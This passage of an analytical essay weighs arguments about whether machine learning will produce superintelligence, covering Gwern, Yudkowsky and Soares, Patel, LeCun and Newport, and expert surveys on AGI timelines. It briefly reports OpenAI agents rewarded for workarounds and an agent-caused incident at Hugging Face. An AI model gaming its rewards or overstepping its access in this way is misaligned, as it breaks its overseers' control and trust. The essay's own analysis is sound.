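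They would also have to resist the commercial temptation to build agents. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools tend to lose to agents for two reasons. The economic reason is that a tool has to wait for a person to approve its advice. If Codex made 300 tool calls in one turn and a programmer spent 20 seconds approving each, the approvals would take 100 minutes. The other reason is that agents learn more than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on. The success of coding agents supports the economic argument, and the ARC-AGI-3 results fit the argument about learning, since a player who could not try out moves would never discover the rules.

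Gwern's argument is about incentives, so it doesn't prove that a superintelligent tool is impossible. A government could require human approval for dangerous kinds of action and accept the loss of speed. But the rule would be expensive to follow, and companies in other countries might ignore it.

Developers might also produce agents without intending to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things. Keeping to an aim, getting around obstacles and trying again after a failure help with almost any hard task, so training will strengthen whatever produces these behaviours. They add that the resulting goals need not match the ones the trainer intended. Their example is that natural selection favoured human ancestors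 who ate energy-rich food, but the descendants of those ancestors invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

The rewards that OpenAI's agents earned for workarounds are a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The tendency still seems weak, though, because in tests by Everitt and colleagues and by Zhou and Ackerman, the models often left skills unused. Neither result shows what longer training on harder tasks would do. It seems safest to say that superintelligence may not need thin agency in principle, but the systems companies are now training for long projects will probably have it.

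### Blind processes and minds

The blindness of training does not rule out a superior mind. Natural selection had no foresight, yet it produced human beings. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the highest level that such a process can reach.

We can learn very little from the counterexample about how much time or how many resources are needed to produce intelligence. Life had existed for billions of years before people appeared, which is why Pearl considers simulated evolution a bad strategy. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that the success of evolution on Earth may also mislead us about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Even if intelligence arises on only one in a trillion planets with life, everyone who wonders about the question lives on one of those planets. So we would find that evolution had succeeded here whether success was common or extremely rare.

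Training has advantages over natural selection in gradients and human writing, but what a process produces also depends on what it selects for. Animals had to survive every danger in their surroundings, whereas a model under reinforcement learning has to score well with a grader. If nobody can write a good grader for choosing a research direction, more reinforcement learning may not improve that ability much. We cannot judge how serious this obstacle is from the analogy with evolution.

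A separate difficulty is Pearl's charge that machine learning systems are model-blind, meaning that they cannot work out the effects of new actions. Such a system would be a poor scientist, and so could hardly be superintelligent. This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone will be enough. Model-blindness is less of a barrier for systems that act. Under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, a competent general agent must have learned the effects of its actions, though it might still fail at counterfactuals.

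### Slow learning, then fast

Fixed weights could delay superintelligence without preventing it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel treats the lack of continual learning as the main reason to expect a delay. He defines AGI as a system that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge work, and expects it within the next decade or two.

Some people expect companies to automate AI research first and leave the problem of continual learning to the automated researchers. Patel finds this very implausible. People have failed to solve the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's learning abilities will do better. One of his readers replied that automated researchers would not have to learn as children do, but only to speed up ordinary research by writing the code, analysing experiments and suggesting new ones. The reader thought this could compress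 the remaining 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3.

That would require research to go about five times as fast. Even the doubling that METR tentatively estimated at Anthropic would only cut ten years of work to five. The reader's scenario therefore requires much more acceleration than anyone has measured, though it also involves more capable systems than those METR studied.

Once machine learning systems can learn from their work, they could improve quickly, because what one copy of a model learns could be passed to the others. A surgeon, by contrast, cannot copy what she learned from a difficult operation into her colleagues. Patel imagines many copies of a model doing different jobs and sending what they learn to a central model, which passes it on to all of them. He calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" because the improvement would come from ordinary work throughout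 the economy and would not require the model to rewrite its own code.

He does not expect one company to pull far ahead. The first version of continual learning will probably be crude, and rivals will soon copy it. The gains from adding copies should also shrink. A thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot in their first year, but the millionth copy would rarely see anything the others had not. These are reasonable guesses about a technology that did not exist when he wrote.

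### LeCun and Newport

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, denies that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison may overstate how much children need to see, because children born blind also grow up to be intelligent.

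LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will eventually go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of leading the answer astray, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays on track is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, the chance of a correct answer is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 1 per cent for 5,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Codex can run a test, read the result and correct its mistake, and models now complete tasks that require far more than 5,000 tokens.

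LeCun's alternative is a system that learns an abstract model of the world, largely from video, and uses it to plan actions that meet its objectives. Such a system would still be machine learning, and would have thin agency by design. His scepticism therefore doesn't support the argument that machine learning can't produce superintelligence because it lacks agency.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is more dismissive in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which he wrote after Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill billions of people. He replies that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that building one would take many important innovations beyond larger language models. He thinks the claim that models will program their own successors repeats an idea from the 1960s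 and lets people avoid the technical details.

He does not base any of this on a lack of agency. He describes AI agents as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day with few problems. He blames the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI, which he compares to a company that sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such behaviour.

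Not knowing how to build something is a bigger obstacle when engineers have to design every part of it. Claude chooses a rhyme before it starts the line, and it learned to do this in training, without anyone writing the procedure. But for the same reason, nobody can promise that further training will produce the abilities that are still missing. Newport's essay does not name the innovations he thinks are necessary, so it is hard to tell which results would change his mind. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI on self-improvement is mixed.

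### What experts expect

Several surveys cover larger groups of researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also surveyed other researchers (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the most quoted result, the 76 per cent in the table below.

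AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest results, released in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Of its members, 264 answered both this round and the first one in 2025. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* summarise a much smaller survey by the website Cybernews.

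| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Published March 2025; 475 researchers | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts | December 2024; 1,580 researchers | When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | The same | When will there be a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated? | 2098 |
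| Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026; its standing panel | If most panellists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that happen? | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Cybernews | 1 to 9 October 2026; 103 researchers | Does it need a fundamental breakthrough? | 52.4% said yes for AGI, 69.6% for superintelligence |

The AAAI question is about scaling up present methods, so someone who expects AGI in ten years from a new method could also have answered "very unlikely". Most researchers can therefore doubt that scaling will be enough, even though a typical answer to the AI Impacts survey is as early as 2042. The AAAI result is consistent with LeCun and Newport's view that something is missing, but it does not show that researchers think machine learning could never supply it. Only 3.9 per cent of Cybernews respondents thought that nobody could build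 AGI, though that sample is too small to be strong evidence.

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote gives a different standard, the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The 2050 forecast also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the even-odds date falls between 2050 and 2065.

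One of the panel's short-term forecasts may prove too cautious. In April 2026, when METR's 80 per cent time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the panel is underestimating progress on software tasks, it may also be placing AGI too late. But the panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, and progress outside software could be slower.

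The AI Impacts figures depend heavily on wording. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap of 69 years in the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks moved only 19 years between the 2016 and 2024 rounds, from 2061 to 2042, so people who quote one of these dates without its question leave out something that affects the date more than eight years of progress in AI did.

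The sample also has problems. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 authors who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less in those venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out, so they predate many of the systems whose results matter most.

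Comparing surveys over time gives another reason for caution. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out more than a decade earlier. They asked experts when there would be an even chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents gave very late dates. The latest AI Impacts survey set a higher standard, yet its median was only two years later. Experts as a whole therefore do not seem to have been pushing the date back, though this does not show that either date is accurate.

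Expert opinion is good evidence about what experts consider possible, what they fear and how much they disagree. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more. Respondents could give any of these answers without a view on whether the AI would have goals of its own.

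Surveys are much weaker evidence about whether or when superintelligence will arrive, because nobody has a record of predicting such an event. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AGI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Knowing exactly how a transformer works gives a researcher no special knowledge of that question. Their earliest example is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output to predict in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.
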